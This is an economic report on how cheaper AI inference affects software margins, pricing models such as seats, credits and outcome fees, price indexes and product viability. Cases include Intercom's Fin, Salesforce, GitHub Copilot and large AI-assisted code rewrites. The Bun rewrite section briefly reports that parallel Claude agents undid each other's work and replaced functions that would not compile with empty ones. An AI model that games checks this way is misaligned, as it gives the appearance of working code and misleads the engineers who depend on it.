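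C3.ai also withdrew its forecast of $210 million to $240 million in revenue for the year. Reuters' *C3.ai withdraws full-year forecast as it shifts to new C3 Code business* (2026) says the company now mainly sells C3 Code, a tool that builds business applications from a plain description, which makes its results harder to predict. EconoTimes' *C3.ai Withdraws Fiscal 2027 Full-Year Guidance as SueWallSt Investigates Potential Claims* (2026) says the company hopes charging by use will improve its gross margin.

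### Margins at companies built around AI

KeyBanc Capital Markets, an investment bank, surveys private software companies every year. Its November 2026 survey divides them into those that sell AI as their main product, those that add AI to broader software, and those still developing AI for customers. EconoTimes' *AI-First Software Firms Grow Faster, But Embedded AI Leads on Margins* (2026) gives the results but not the number of companies surveyed.

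The median AI-first company increased its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, by 34% in 2025. Growth was 22% at companies that added AI to existing software and 9% at those still developing their AI. But the median AI-first company also made a larger loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, equal to 12% of revenue, compared with 1% at the median company that added AI.

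Inference may not be the main cause of the larger loss. AI-first companies had $117,000 of recurring revenue per employee, compared with $201,000 at companies with added AI, so payroll could use up most of their revenue. Young companies also tend to hire ahead of sales.

In the survey, companies that spent more than 5% of revenue on AI had a median gross margin of 66%, compared with 78% for those that spent less than 2%. AI spending probably explains only part of that 12-point gap. If the typical heavy spender spent 10% of revenue on AI and the typical light spender 1%, AI would account for nine points at most, and less if some of the money went to coding tools for their own staff.

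ICONIQ's survey covered only AI products. Nicolo reports that their gross margin averaged 41% in 2024 and that the executives surveyed projected 52% for 2026. In *AI and the Future of Software*, BCG advises established software companies to expect margins of 50–60% on AI-first products in the short term. According to 刘, BCG also thinks some products that depend on frontier models may never reach 80–90%.

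An 11-point margin gain in two years is substantial, but much smaller than the fall in AI prices. Direct costs went from 59 cents per dollar of revenue to a projected 48 cents, a drop of 19%. Over two years, Epoch AI's average rate would cut the cost of a fixed level of AI performance by more than 99%. Some of the 59 cents paid for hosting and support, which haven't become cheaper nearly as fast. Most of the remaining difference must have gone into better models, more use or lower prices for customers, but the survey average doesn't show how much went to each.

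### Why margins fall while AI gets cheaper

A company's overall margin can fall even as the margin on its AI products improves, if those products are less profitable than its older software and make up a growing share of revenue. Suppose the older software has an 80% margin, and the AI products have a 41% margin and bring in 5% of revenue. The overall margin is 78%. Two years later, the older software still has an 80% margin and the AI margin has risen to 52%, but AI products now bring in a quarter of revenue, so the overall margin has dropped to 73%.

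Snowflake's results look much like this. If its older business still earns a 76% margin and its AI workloads earn 50%, AI would need to be only about 13% of product revenue to cause the whole decline. The 50% is a guess, and management blamed AI for only part of the pressure, but a fairly small AI business could lower the average margin by three points.

Other software companies are moving in the same direction. KeyBanc's respondents expected AI-driven recurring revenue to grow 128% in 2026 and reach 12% of the total. With total revenue growing around 23%, AI's share would roughly double in a year.

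The AI bill for a single product can also rise if usage grows faster than prices fall. Suppose the company with the $2 bill adds an agent that uses 65 times as much AI at a thirteenth of the old unit cost, raising the bill to $10. If the company charges $10 more for the agent, gross profit rises from $83 to $85, but gross margin falls from 83% to 77%. If competitors offer a similar agent at no extra charge, the company has to do the same, and gross profit falls to $75.

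Companies often fail to forecast such growth. In KeyBanc's survey, 44% of respondents had spent more on AI than they budgeted for the year so far, and 24% were more than a fifth over. The reason they gave most often was higher token use than forecast. One builder in ICONIQ's *State of AI 2026* (2026) budgeted 10 cents for each run of an automated task but paid over $1.50, because the agents repeatedly retried and corrected their own work. That 15-fold increase would cancel a year of price falls at Epoch AI's average rate.

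Whether a lower margin reduces a company's gross profit depends on what the AI product replaces. A new product with a 52% gross margin adds 52 cents of gross profit per dollar of sales if the customer would otherwise have spent that dollar elsewhere. If the customer would have spent it on the same company's older software, which has an 80% margin, the company's gross profit falls by 28 cents. Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, says the money for its AI assistant comes mainly from customers canceling other vendors' reporting tools.

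In The Jerusalem Post's *AI didn't kill SaaS margins, flawed pricing and revenue management did*, Erez Agmon argues that software companies lose money because their billing systems fail to charge for everything customers use, not because of AI. Agmon runs a company that sells billing systems. A survey of about 100 finance leaders by his company and PwC found that more than 30% of software companies lose over 5% of revenue this way. If a company with $100 of revenue and a 65% margin failed to collect $5, its margin would drop to about 63%. That drop is worth fixing, but it is much smaller than the gap in margins between older software and AI products.

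### Software shares in 2026

An index of 153 listed enterprise software companies had fallen 23.8% by 10 April 2026. PitchBook's *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (2026) traces the panic to Anthropic's announcement of a plugin for legal work. PitchBook wrote in *Private Equity's Exposure to the Software Reckoning* (2026) that many software shares were trading near five-year lows, and it thought markets were pricing in aggressive disruption.

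By 10 November the index had risen 25% from its low, but after a 23.8% loss it was still about 5% below where it started. 钛媒体 nonetheless treats the rise as proof that the pessimists were wrong. The index gives every company equal weight, so it can hide large differences between them. Before the December results, Snowflake's shares were up 35% for the year, while Salesforce's were down about 27%.

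Share prices reflect only what investors expect, and early in 2026 investors seem to have expected lost customers more than higher AI bills. J.P. Morgan's *Q3 2026 Software Market Trends Report* (2026) describes valuations falling despite solid business results, as investors reconsidered which companies AI would help.

Investors' reaction to the December results fits that reading. Snowflake reported a lower gross margin, and its shares rose more than 10% in late trading. Salesforce reported a higher operating margin but forecast slower growth than analysts wanted, and its shares fell more than 10%. C3.ai's shares fell 34.5% by the next day's close. Investors appeared willing to accept a lower margin from Snowflake because its sales were growing by 45%.

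## How cheaper AI changes what software customers pay for

A software company can pass on the savings from cheaper AI by lowering its price or by giving customers more for the same money. It can also change what it charges for. In 2025 and 2026, several sellers began charging for tokens, actions or finished jobs, often alongside their existing per-user fee, while their list prices mostly stayed the same. How a contract charges for AI determines who gets the savings when inference becomes cheaper, at least until the contract ends.

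### Four ways to charge for the same work

Under seat pricing, the customer pays a fixed amount for each person who uses the software. Under usage pricing, the customer pays for what the software consumes, such as tokens. Credits are units that the customer buys in advance and spends on particular actions, at a rate the seller sets. Under outcome pricing, the customer pays only for a result, such as a support question that the software answers without human help.

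Suppose a retailer has 1,000 support cases a month, and an AI agent resolves them all with 30 cents of inference each. Four sellers offer the same agent for $1,000 a month:

- ten seats at $100 each
- a $700 fee plus tokens at the model developer's price
- credits worth 25 cents per action, with four actions per case
- $1 per resolved case

Each seller keeps $700 after paying for inference. The table shows how four separate changes would affect what the retailer pays and what the seller keeps, in that order.

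| Pricing | Twice as many cases | Twice the tokens per case | Agent fails on half the cases | Inference 13-fold cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | $1,000 / $400 | $1,000 / $400 | $1,000 / $700 | $1,000 / $977 |
| Usage | $1,300 / $700 | $1,300 / $700 | $1,000 / $700 | $723 / $700 |
| Credits | $2,000 / $1,400 | $1,000 / $400 | $1,000 / $700 | $1,000 / $977 |
| Outcomes | $2,000 / $1,400 | $1,000 / $400 | $500 / $200 | $1,000 / $977 |

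Under per-seat pricing, the seller bears the whole cost of heavy use. Under usage pricing, the customer bears that cost but also gets the saving when tokens become cheaper, provided the seller's rate follows the AI developer's price. A seller that fixes its price per token for a year keeps the saving, as it would under per-seat pricing.

With credits, the retailer bears the risk that the agent takes more actions, and the seller bears the risk that each action uses more tokens. The seller can also raise the number of credits an action costs, which customers may notice less than a higher price. With outcome pricing, the retailer pays for additional cases, while the seller bears the cost of difficult cases and failures.

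Many products combine these methods. 刘 reports that BCG thinks a mix of seats and usage suits most high-value AI applications better than charging purely by outcome. People in the industry also told 刘 that outcome pricing doesn't work for every product, because some results are hard to measure. The value of a sales forecast, for example, is harder to measure than the number of resolved support cases. Deloitte notes that buyers may expect software with AI to cost about as much as their old software, which makes the extra usage charge in mixed pricing hard to sell.

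### A support case that costs $1

In the outcome plan, a 13-fold fall cuts the cost of inference from 30 cents to about 2 cents per case. At the current price of $1, the seller's profit before other costs rises from 70 cents to almost 98. A rival with the same costs could charge 80 cents and earn about 78, more than the first seller earned before the fall. If competition pushed the profit back to 70 cents, the price would settle near 72 cents, saving the retailer 28%. At that profit, even free inference would save the retailer only 30%.

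The support agent Fin is a close real example. Intercom, which later renamed itself Fin, launched it in 2023. About two and a half years later, in *The Customer Service Revolution*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, chief executive Eoghan McCabe recalled being told that each resolution would cost Intercom $1.21. The company charged $0.99 anyway and lost money at first. McCabe said Fin later reached gross margins typical of software. He gave no figure, but a 75% margin on $0.99 would mean a cost of about 25 cents per resolution, roughly a fifth of the $1.21.

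At Epoch AI's average rate, the cost of a fixed level of performance would have fallen more than 500-fold in that time. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said that the cost per token had fallen a lot but that Fin was doing much more work. It handled harder questions, drew on more material for each answer, and used additional systems to check its sources.

The price customers pay for Intercom's Fin did not fall with the cost. Activant Capital describes $0.99 as a cut from $2, but Intercom's executives, who are probably the better source, describe it as the launch price. Fin's pricing page, *Get the #1 AI Agent*, still lists $0.99. So does *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026* (Abbas, 2026), a guide from another support software company, updated on 13 October.

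McCabe based the price on what a resolution is worth to the customer. Intercom calculated that its own staff cost $26 per resolution, including offices and benefits, and some companies told McCabe that theirs cost as little as $5. A customer saving at least $4 on each case has little reason to argue over a few cents of inference. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Dave Lynch, Intercom's vice president of engineering, said that tying the price to the cost of the model forces a discussion about the seller's margin. Charging by outcome avoids or at least delays that discussion.

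Competitors have not forced Fin to cut its price either. IDC's *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents* puts Zendesk's starting price in 2025 at $1.50 per automated resolution, and Salesforce lists $2 for a resolution by its Help Agent. Fin was already cheaper than both. It also has one fewer competitor, because Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy it for about $3.6 billion. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised one of Fin's investors, reported on 10 September that the sale was complete.

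The definition of a billable result seems to have changed more than the price. Stripe says Fin originally charged only when a customer confirmed that the answer had solved the problem. According to its pricing page, Fin now counts a case as resolved if the customer asks for no further help after the last answer. Abbas says that includes customers who go quiet for 24 hours. Fin also charges $0.99 when it completes a procedure that the business designed to end with a handoff to a person, and $9.99 when it identifies a promising sales prospect. If Stripe's description is exact, some conversations that were once free now cost money, so a price index that tracked only the $0.99 fee would miss an increase.

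### Why buyers avoid long contracts and sellers offer them

A long contract at a fixed price becomes less attractive when competitors' prices are falling. Suppose the retailer expects 100,000 cases a year and signs a three-year contract at $1 per case, or $300,000 in total. If the cost of inference falls 13-fold each year and competition passes on the whole saving at each renewal, one-year contracts would cost $1.00, then about $0.72, then about $0.70 per case, or about $242,000 over the three years. The seller would have to discount the three-year contract by more than 19% to make it cheaper for the retailer.

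A long contract would be far worse for a customer buying inference directly. Three years at a fixed 30 cents per case would cost $90,000, compared with about $32,500 with yearly renewals. Martindale's warning about loyalty to a single vendor therefore applies much more strongly to buyers of AI models than to most buyers of finished software.

Even for software, the calculation depends on sellers cutting their prices. A company that agreed in 2023 to pay Fin's launch price for three years would have paid no more than the list price, because the list price never fell.

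Sellers like long contracts partly because sellers keep any saving on inference until renewal. A contract also guarantees revenue and gives the seller time to recover the cost of winning the customer. Intercom offers discounts to customers who commit to Fin in advance.

Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, told Stripe that finance chiefs like paying per seat because the bill is relatively fixed. When they pay for outcomes, she said, they don't know how many conversations they will have or how many the agent will resolve. To give buyers some certainty, Intercom began selling a year's supply of resolutions that customers can use at any time. A tax firm, for example, can use most of its supply in April without paying for that volume every month.

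A fixed price can hurt the seller if its product starts using more AI, as GitHub found with its Copilot coding assistant. When GitHub changed its billing in June 2026, individual subscribers who had paid for a year kept their old plan. But GitHub raised the multipliers that determine how quickly each model uses up a subscriber's allowance, so the same annual price bought less AI.

### When agents replace users

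Cheaper inference lowers the cost of an AI feature. A capable agent can also reduce the number of people who need the software, which cuts revenue for a company that charges per seat, even if the price of a seat stays the same.

O'Reilly described a customer with 1,000 support employees who might need only 200 seats once Fin was handling much of their work. At Intercom's lowest listed price of $29 per seat, monthly seat revenue would fall from $29,000 to $5,800. To replace the lost $23,200, Intercom would need about 23,400 paid Fin outcomes a month, or 29 for each seat lost. A support employee would normally handle many more cases than that, so Intercom would earn more from Fin than it lost on seats. A company that sold only seats would have no outcome revenue to offset the loss. Intercom now lets customers move committed spending from seats to resolutions.

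The price of inference has little to do with this loss of seats. Even at its original cost of $1.21, Fin was much cheaper than the $5 to $26 that a person cost, so the number of employees needed depended mainly on how many cases Fin could resolve. By the time of the podcast it resolved 65%, up more than 30 percentage points. Reid credited most of that gain to better ways of finding and using information, and only a few points to better models. Raising the rate to 80% would cut the cases left for people by 43%, while another 13-fold fall in the price of inference might not remove any. Inference costs would matter more for long tasks, where an agent can cost nearly as much as a person.

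Job losses were still rare among Fin's customers when McCabe and Reid gave the interview. Most support teams had more work than they could handle, so they used Fin to serve more customers, and it affected hiring plans more than existing jobs. Revenue from per-seat pricing may therefore stop growing well before it falls.

The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated on 1 July that agents expose up to $234 billion of spending on business applications to "agentic arbitrage" between then and 2030. Gartner defines this as agents completing tasks across several systems, so that people have less need to use each system's own interface. The amount would be about 20% of spending on SaaS business applications in 2030, which implies a total of nearly $1.2 trillion.

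Gartner does not explain in the announcement how it reached $234 billion, and the words "up to" make that figure a maximum. Spending at risk is not necessarily lost, because an existing seller could win it back by selling its own agent. George Brocklehurst, a managing vice president at Gartner, called the change "less an apocalypse and more of a metamorphosis". He expects SaaS to survive in another form, with both established companies and newcomers taking revenue from older products.

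Another Gartner forecast from the same month supports the idea that money will move rather than disappear. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026) reports that Gartner expects spending on agents built into software to grow from $88.2 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2030. That increase is almost four times the amount at risk, although the two forecasts may count some of the same products. Gartner expects spending on chatbots and assistants built into business software to peak at $272.6 billion in 2027 and then decline, so some of the spending on agents would replace spending on earlier AI features.

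### What Salesforce and GitHub now charge

Salesforce first charged $2 for each conversation with its Agentforce agents. On 15 May 2025, it added a credit system that charges $0.10 for each action, such as updating a customer's record (Salesforce, 2025). Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* gives the example of a shopper asking where an order is, which takes two actions and costs $0.20. A business with 600 such requests a month would pay $120 with credits, compared with $1,200 by the conversation.

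Paying Salesforce by the action instead of by the conversation cuts the price of simple requests by 90%. Salesforce justified the change by arguing that a single price doesn't suit jobs of different value, not by citing cheaper inference. It compared paying a lawyer $300 an hour with paying a neighbor's teenager $30 to mow the lawn. A conversation with more than 20 actions would cost more under the new method. Salesforce doesn't let a customer use both methods in the same account, so a business can't pay by the action for short conversations and by the conversation for long ones.

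The price of an action hasn't fallen. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026), dated 3 February, lists a standard action at 20 credits, which is still $0.10. *Salesforce Agentforce Credits & Cost Model* (2026), a guide updated in November, gives the same price. At Epoch AI's average rate, the cost of a given level of AI performance would have fallen about 45-fold over those 18 months.

Salesforce still sells seats too. A $125 monthly seat gives an employee unmetered use of agents and some other AI tools. A $5 license gives access to agents, but the customer pays credits for what they do. Leaving aside the extra tools, the $125 plan is cheaper above about 1,200 actions a month. Heavy users therefore have reason to choose it, and Salesforce then bears the cost of their extra use.

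GitHub has moved in the other direction by making customers pay for heavy use. *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026) reports that GitHub announced the change to Copilot on 27 April 2026. The new billing began on 1 June. Subscription prices stayed the same, at $10 a month for Copilot Pro and $19 per user for the business plan. Each plan now includes credits worth the same amount as the subscription, and GitHub deducts them according to the tokens used and each model's published price. Simple code suggestions are still included and don't use credits.

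A programmer on Copilot Pro who uses $30 of tokens a month would now pay $30. GitHub has removed the old plan's option to continue with a cheaper model at no extra cost after running out of requests. If the same work cost one-thirteenth as much, it would use $2.31 of tokens, and the programmer would pay the $10 minimum. The bill would fall by two-thirds, while the cost of the AI would fall by 92%. A programmer using $5 of tokens would pay $10 both before and after the fall.

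Copilot is the clearest case of a seller passing on the developer's prices, but its new plan still raised bills for its heaviest users. GitHub called the old plan "no longer sustainable". Lower token prices had not offset the growth in the number of tokens each session used.

### OpenAI wants to charge for finished work

Model developers are interested in outcome pricing too. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference that she would love "to get us away from token-counting". Roytburg reports that Friar wants businesses to pay only for completed work. Buyers who pay by the token can gain a lot from price cuts such as OpenAI's 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna.

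Charging for completed work could let OpenAI keep more of such savings. If a software company buys 30 cents of tokens to resolve a case, a 13-fold price cut lowers its cost to about 2 cents. If it instead pays OpenAI a fixed 30 cents per resolved case, its cost stays the same and OpenAI keeps the 28-cent saving until a competitor offers a better price. Completed work is also harder to compare than tokens, because two sellers may define a resolved case differently.

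In exchange, OpenAI would take on the risk of paying for failed attempts, and it would have to agree with each customer on what counts as finished. It would also compete more directly with software companies such as Fin, whose business is turning tokens into completed work. Friar described a wish and gave no prices or dates. O'Reilly told Stripe that companies still charging purely by token in two years would be outliers, but she was speaking for a company that already charged by outcome.

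### Whether software has become cheaper

US official statistics don't show a fall in software prices to match the fall in the cost of AI. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve, examines the index of software prices that US households pay. The index had fallen by an average of 5.3% a year for 25 years, but between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 73%, or about 20% in four months.

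Part of the index's rise had nothing to do with software, because the underlying price data also cover flash drives and blank discs. The best-selling flash drives became about 70% more expensive over the same period, as AI data centers bought up memory chips. Barbarino and colleagues attribute between a tenth and a quarter of the index's rise to these items, depending on how much weight the items get.

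However, removing the flash drives and discs would not lower the rate much. Barbarino and colleagues subtract those items' contribution but don't increase software's weight to compensate. Their figures imply that software alone rose at an annual rate of about 74%, almost the same as the whole category.

Quality makes a larger difference. The official index uses the matched-model method, so a spreadsheet program that adds an AI assistant and raises its price can simply look more expensive. Barbarino and colleagues compared successive versions of three leading AI model families and found an average improvement of 39% on benchmarks over roughly the same four months. If a quarter of that improvement carried over to ordinary software, annual software price inflation would drop from 74% to 31%. If half did, it would drop to about 2%. Nobody has measured how much carries over, so the adjustment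 shows how uncertain the index is but can't establish the true change in prices.

AI features may also have caused some of the increase. A seller whose flat subscription includes AI may raise the price to cover customers' growing use of it. The index then records a higher price, even though customers also get more AI. Barbarino and colleagues mention this possibility but don't estimate its size.

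The rise in consumer software prices seems to have slowed or reversed since June 2026. Hoenig (2026), in *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*, reports that consumer prices for software and accessories were a record 17% higher that month than a year earlier. They then fell 2.2% in August and 1.5% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). The October figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the true change could have been zero. A yearly change for October is unavailable because a lapse in government funding prevented the Bureau from collecting survey data in October 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Price Index News Release*, 2026).

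These consumer figures cover only a small part of the software market because the consumer price index excludes business purchases, such as what a bank pays Salesforce. Software and accessories make up 0.03% of the index. Producer prices, which measure what sellers receive, are closer to what businesses pay. The Federal Reserve's *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation, Accessible Data* (2026) shows producer prices for application software rising in early 2026 at an annual rate of about 30%, or about 9% over four months. That was the fastest rate in a series that begins in 2015. Barbarino and colleagues caution that the increase may be partly seasonal, since software prices followed a similar pattern in 2023 and 2024.

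Business software became slightly cheaper before that. FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026), which covers companies' investment in software, shows a 3.2% fall between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. But prices rose 1.7% in the third quarter of 2025, and the data end before the 2026 increase. The annual fall is also in line with the slow decline in software prices over previous decades, so it is little evidence that cheaper AI was responsible.

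Software budgets are also rising. In July, Hale (2026) reported in *Experts warn software budgets could be set to soar* that analysts linked the increase to growing AI bills. In May, Gartner forecast that spending on AI software would grow 60% in 2026, from $283 billion to $453 billion, and another 41% in 2027.

Spending can rise without prices rising, because companies may be buying more software or replacing other purchases. In July, Gartner forecast that spending on generative AI models would more than double in 2026, even though the price of a given level of performance was falling quickly.

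## Which products become worth selling as AI gets cheaper

Sellers of existing software mostly kept their list prices while inference became cheaper. Premise 5 is about work that nobody had automated because the AI would have cost more than the result was worth. The product's other costs also affect how soon cheaper AI makes this work worth automating.

### How long a product has to wait

A product is viable when:

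value of a task to the customer > inference + checking + other costs

The value is the most a customer would pay for one finished task. Other costs include hosting, support and the damage from mistakes. Subtracting checking and other costs from the value gives the most the seller can afford to spend on inference. If inference costs more than that today, then:

waiting time in years = ln(current inference cost ÷ affordable inference cost) ÷ annual log rate of decline

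Suppose a service answers questions about long insurance policies. Each answer uses $5 of inference, and customers would pay $0.50. With no other costs, the price of inference has to fall 10-fold for the service to break even. If the price falls 13-fold a year, that takes about 11 months (ln 10 / ln 13 ≈ 0.9 years). The table shows the wait at slower rates, and with a person checking each answer.

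| Fall in inference cost | No checking | 40 cents of checking | 60 cents of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Epoch AI's average) | 11 months | 18 months | never |
| 4.7-fold a year (two-year-old performance) | 18 months | 2.5 years | never |
| Log rate of 0.51 (Zhu's hedonic index) | 4.5 years | 7.7 years | never |
| Log rate of 0.07 (keeping the same model) | 33 years | 56 years | never |

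If checking costs 40 cents per answer, only 10 cents remain for inference, so the cost of inference must fall 50-fold. If checking costs 60 cents, the service would lose 10 cents on every answer even if the AI were free. A more reliable model could make that service viable by reducing how often a person has to check. If only one answer in three needed checking, the average checking cost would be 20 cents per answer, and the service would break even in about 13 months if inference costs fell 13-fold a year.

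The formula assumes that some model can already do the task and that costs fall at a constant rate, but costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance. If the annual rate of decline slowed steadily on a log scale over two years, from Epoch AI's 75-fold to its 4.7-fold, the 10-fold fall would take about 7 months instead of 11.

A product's costs can fall much more slowly than the formula implies, because sellers use part of the progress to improve the product. If the support agent Fin earns a 75% margin, its cost per resolved case has fallen at a log rate of only about 0.6, close to Zhu's index.

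### Products that gain most

Cheaper inference helps most when a product uses a model many times for a task it can already do, such as reading every document in an archive. To find out how often scientists reuse datasets from the DANDI Archive, an online collection of neuroscience data, CatalystNeuro needed a model to read about 10,000 papers and judge whether each one had reused the data.

In August 2026 one pass through all the papers cost a little over $100, or about a cent per paper. The same pass would have cost several thousand dollars in March, and a year earlier no model with that level of ability was available at any price. The lower cost let the team read every paper instead of a sample. Dichter also tracks the cost per task at one score on a broad index of AI ability. That cost fell from $1.22 in February to $0.022 in August, a 55-fold drop in less than six months, which is much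 faster than Epoch AI's average rate.

Free assistants funded by advertising need cheap inference because each user brings in little money. At the September prices of OpenAI's models, a person who sends 10 requests a day, each with a few pages of text, would cost about 17 cents a month to serve on GPT-6 Luna and $3.30 on GPT-6 Sol. If advertisers paid $1 a month to reach that person, the revenue would cover Luna but not Sol. If the cost of AI performance fell 13-fold a year, that $1 would cover Sol's level of performance in under six months.

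Some products make hundreds of model calls for one user. In an April 2025 Fortune commentary, the startup investor Thiyagarajan Maruthavanan described a startup whose product ran 500 GPT-4 queries per session. That would have cost $5 per user in 2023, and by then it cost less than 50 cents. Few free services could survive at $5 a session. Even 50 cents is a lot to spend on one visitor, and the startup still complained about the cost.

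The March essay *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that an agent running day and night costs about $24 a month on the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 and $691 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both figures work out to roughly 57 million output tokens a month and seem to leave out input, so an agent that keeps rereading long documents would cost more. The essay also says DeepSeek V3.2 is not capable enough for the work. The same output would cost about $29 a month on GPT-6 Luna, which came out six months after the essay.

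Suppose a small shop would pay $30 a month for an agent that watches its orders and stock. An agent that costs $691 a month to run would be too expensive for the shop, but if that cost fell 13-fold a year, it would reach $30 in about 15 months.

There may soon be enough computing power for a great many such agents. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI estimate based on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits production of AI chips. The estimate converts the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 into a number of chips, then multiplies by how many agents each chip can run at once. If all the chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap model, they could support about 1.9 billion agents. Running nonstop, those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

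The same chips could support only 30 to 170 million agents running frontier models, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Both figures are estimates of what the hardware could run, and Epoch AI treats demand as an open question. Even at $24 a month each, 1.9 billion agents would cost customers about $550 billion a year, whereas the March essay estimated the major AI providers' combined annualized revenue at about $90 billion.

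A model that runs on the user's own device costs the software company nothing per request, since the user pays for the hardware and electricity. Such products become practical once a small enough model can do the job. Maruthavanan cites a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters that scored 89.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. A company could sell a mathematics tutor built on it for a single payment, as software companies did before subscriptions, and heavy users would not reduce its profit.

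### Products that gain least

Waiting doesn't help a product that must always use the newest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models has been rising, so the rate in the formula has the wrong sign for such a product. In *瑞银企业调研*, 赵 describes an August survey by the bank UBS in which one company had offered its customers frontier models at a fixed price. The cost of the models reduced its margin, and it may have to change its pricing.

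Products whose results an expert must check also gain little from cheaper AI. In the legal test that Harvey published, an attempt at a task cost $9.54 with Anthropic's Opus and $0.84 with a retrained open-weight model. If a lawyer who costs $200 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each result, that adds $50. Switching to the cheaper model then cuts the inference cost by 91% but the total cost by only 15%, from $59.54 to $50.84.

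Better models should eventually reduce the need for checking, but they had not removed it by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November test of six models on the organization's own work tasks. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

Legal accountability adds a cost that depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a company prepares tax returns and promises to pay for any mistakes. If 1% of returns contain an error that costs $2,000, it should expect to pay $20 per return. Cutting the cost of inference from $5 to 38 cents per return lowers the combined cost from $25 to $20.38, a saving of $4.62. A model that made half as many errors would save $10, so the company should probably buy the more accurate model even at a much higher price.

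### What it costs to write a large program

AI can also make a product viable by lowering the cost of writing it. In the two best-documented cases, both rewrites of existing programs, the tokens cost more than the lead engineer's time.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Moving the 535,496 lines of code took 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features, and he says the team would never have done that.

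Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For every copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others checked that code for faults. He watched the process for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point the copies undid each other's work, and later they replaced functions that would not compile with empty ones. He could tell when the new version behaved like the old one because Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks.

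The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this was not an ordinary customer's bill. Multiplying his token counts by Fable 5's prices gives the same total. Rereading stored text accounts for about $72,000 of it. After Anthropic cut the price of stored text in September, the same work would have cost about $111,500, a third less.

If an engineer costs $10,000 a month, the three engineers would have cost $360,000, so the port cost roughly half as much and was 33 times faster. Tokens made up nearly the whole cost, so a further price fall matters much more here than for a programmer who uses $200 of tokens a month. If the price fell 13-fold, the tokens would cost about $13,000.

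GitHub's engineers did a rewrite of similar size, moving the program that runs Copilot's agents to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the AI bill at about $120,000 and the work of the lead engineer, Stephen Toub, at roughly three weeks. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. According to the summary of *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

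Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software. The $120,000 doesn't include the teammates' time, and GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". The project took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). No person read all of the new code. Both companies had a commercial interest, since GitHub sells Copilot and Anthropic sells Claude. The engineers who led the rewrites also supplied the estimates of what people would have needed to do the same work.

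A new product would probably need more human work than a rewrite. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents especially well because the old program shows what the new one should do. Someone inventing a product has to decide which features it needs and how it should feel to use, and no test can settle those choices in advance. Even rebuilding an existing app can take far more than Toub's three weeks of work. Shopify's core team of six engineers took 12 weeks to rebuild its Shop app, or about 72 weeks of work in total.

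Older systems may be harder to rewrite than Bun. A Microsoft job advertisement set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Responding to it in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernize a system of several million lines within months. Sumner's port was faster than the advertised pace, but a bank's old payment system may not have a million automatic checks, or anyone who remembers why it works as it does.

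### Building instead of buying

Cheaper programming lets customers write their own replacements for software they rent. *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本* (李) summarizes a report from The Information about small American companies that did this. At least five, with 20 to 70 employees each, had dropped Salesforce or HubSpot within six months. The table gives four examples.

| Company | Staff | What it replaced | Reported saving or old cost | New running cost |
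|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hank AI (medical software) | 24 | Salesforce | cost $40,000 a year | $500 a year |
| Atonom (startup) | 45 | Salesforce | cost $40,000 a year | $1,200 a year |
| Greenleaf Management (property) | 55 | Salesforce and two property systems | saves about $100,000 a year | $300 a month |
| Seawolves (rugby team) | 70 | Salesforce and a ticketing system | spending down about $100,000 | not given |

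The running costs are too low to include much staff time. Four of the Seawolves' engineers spent four months on their app. At $10,000 a month each, their work would cost $160,000, which would take 19 months to recover if the app saves $100,000 a year. Hank AI saves $39,500 a year, enough to pay a programmer for about four months. If maintaining the new program takes more than a third of one person's time, keeping Salesforce would have been cheaper. Greenleaf's saving is easier to believe because the company had been paying a full-time employee and a consultant just to manage its Salesforce account.

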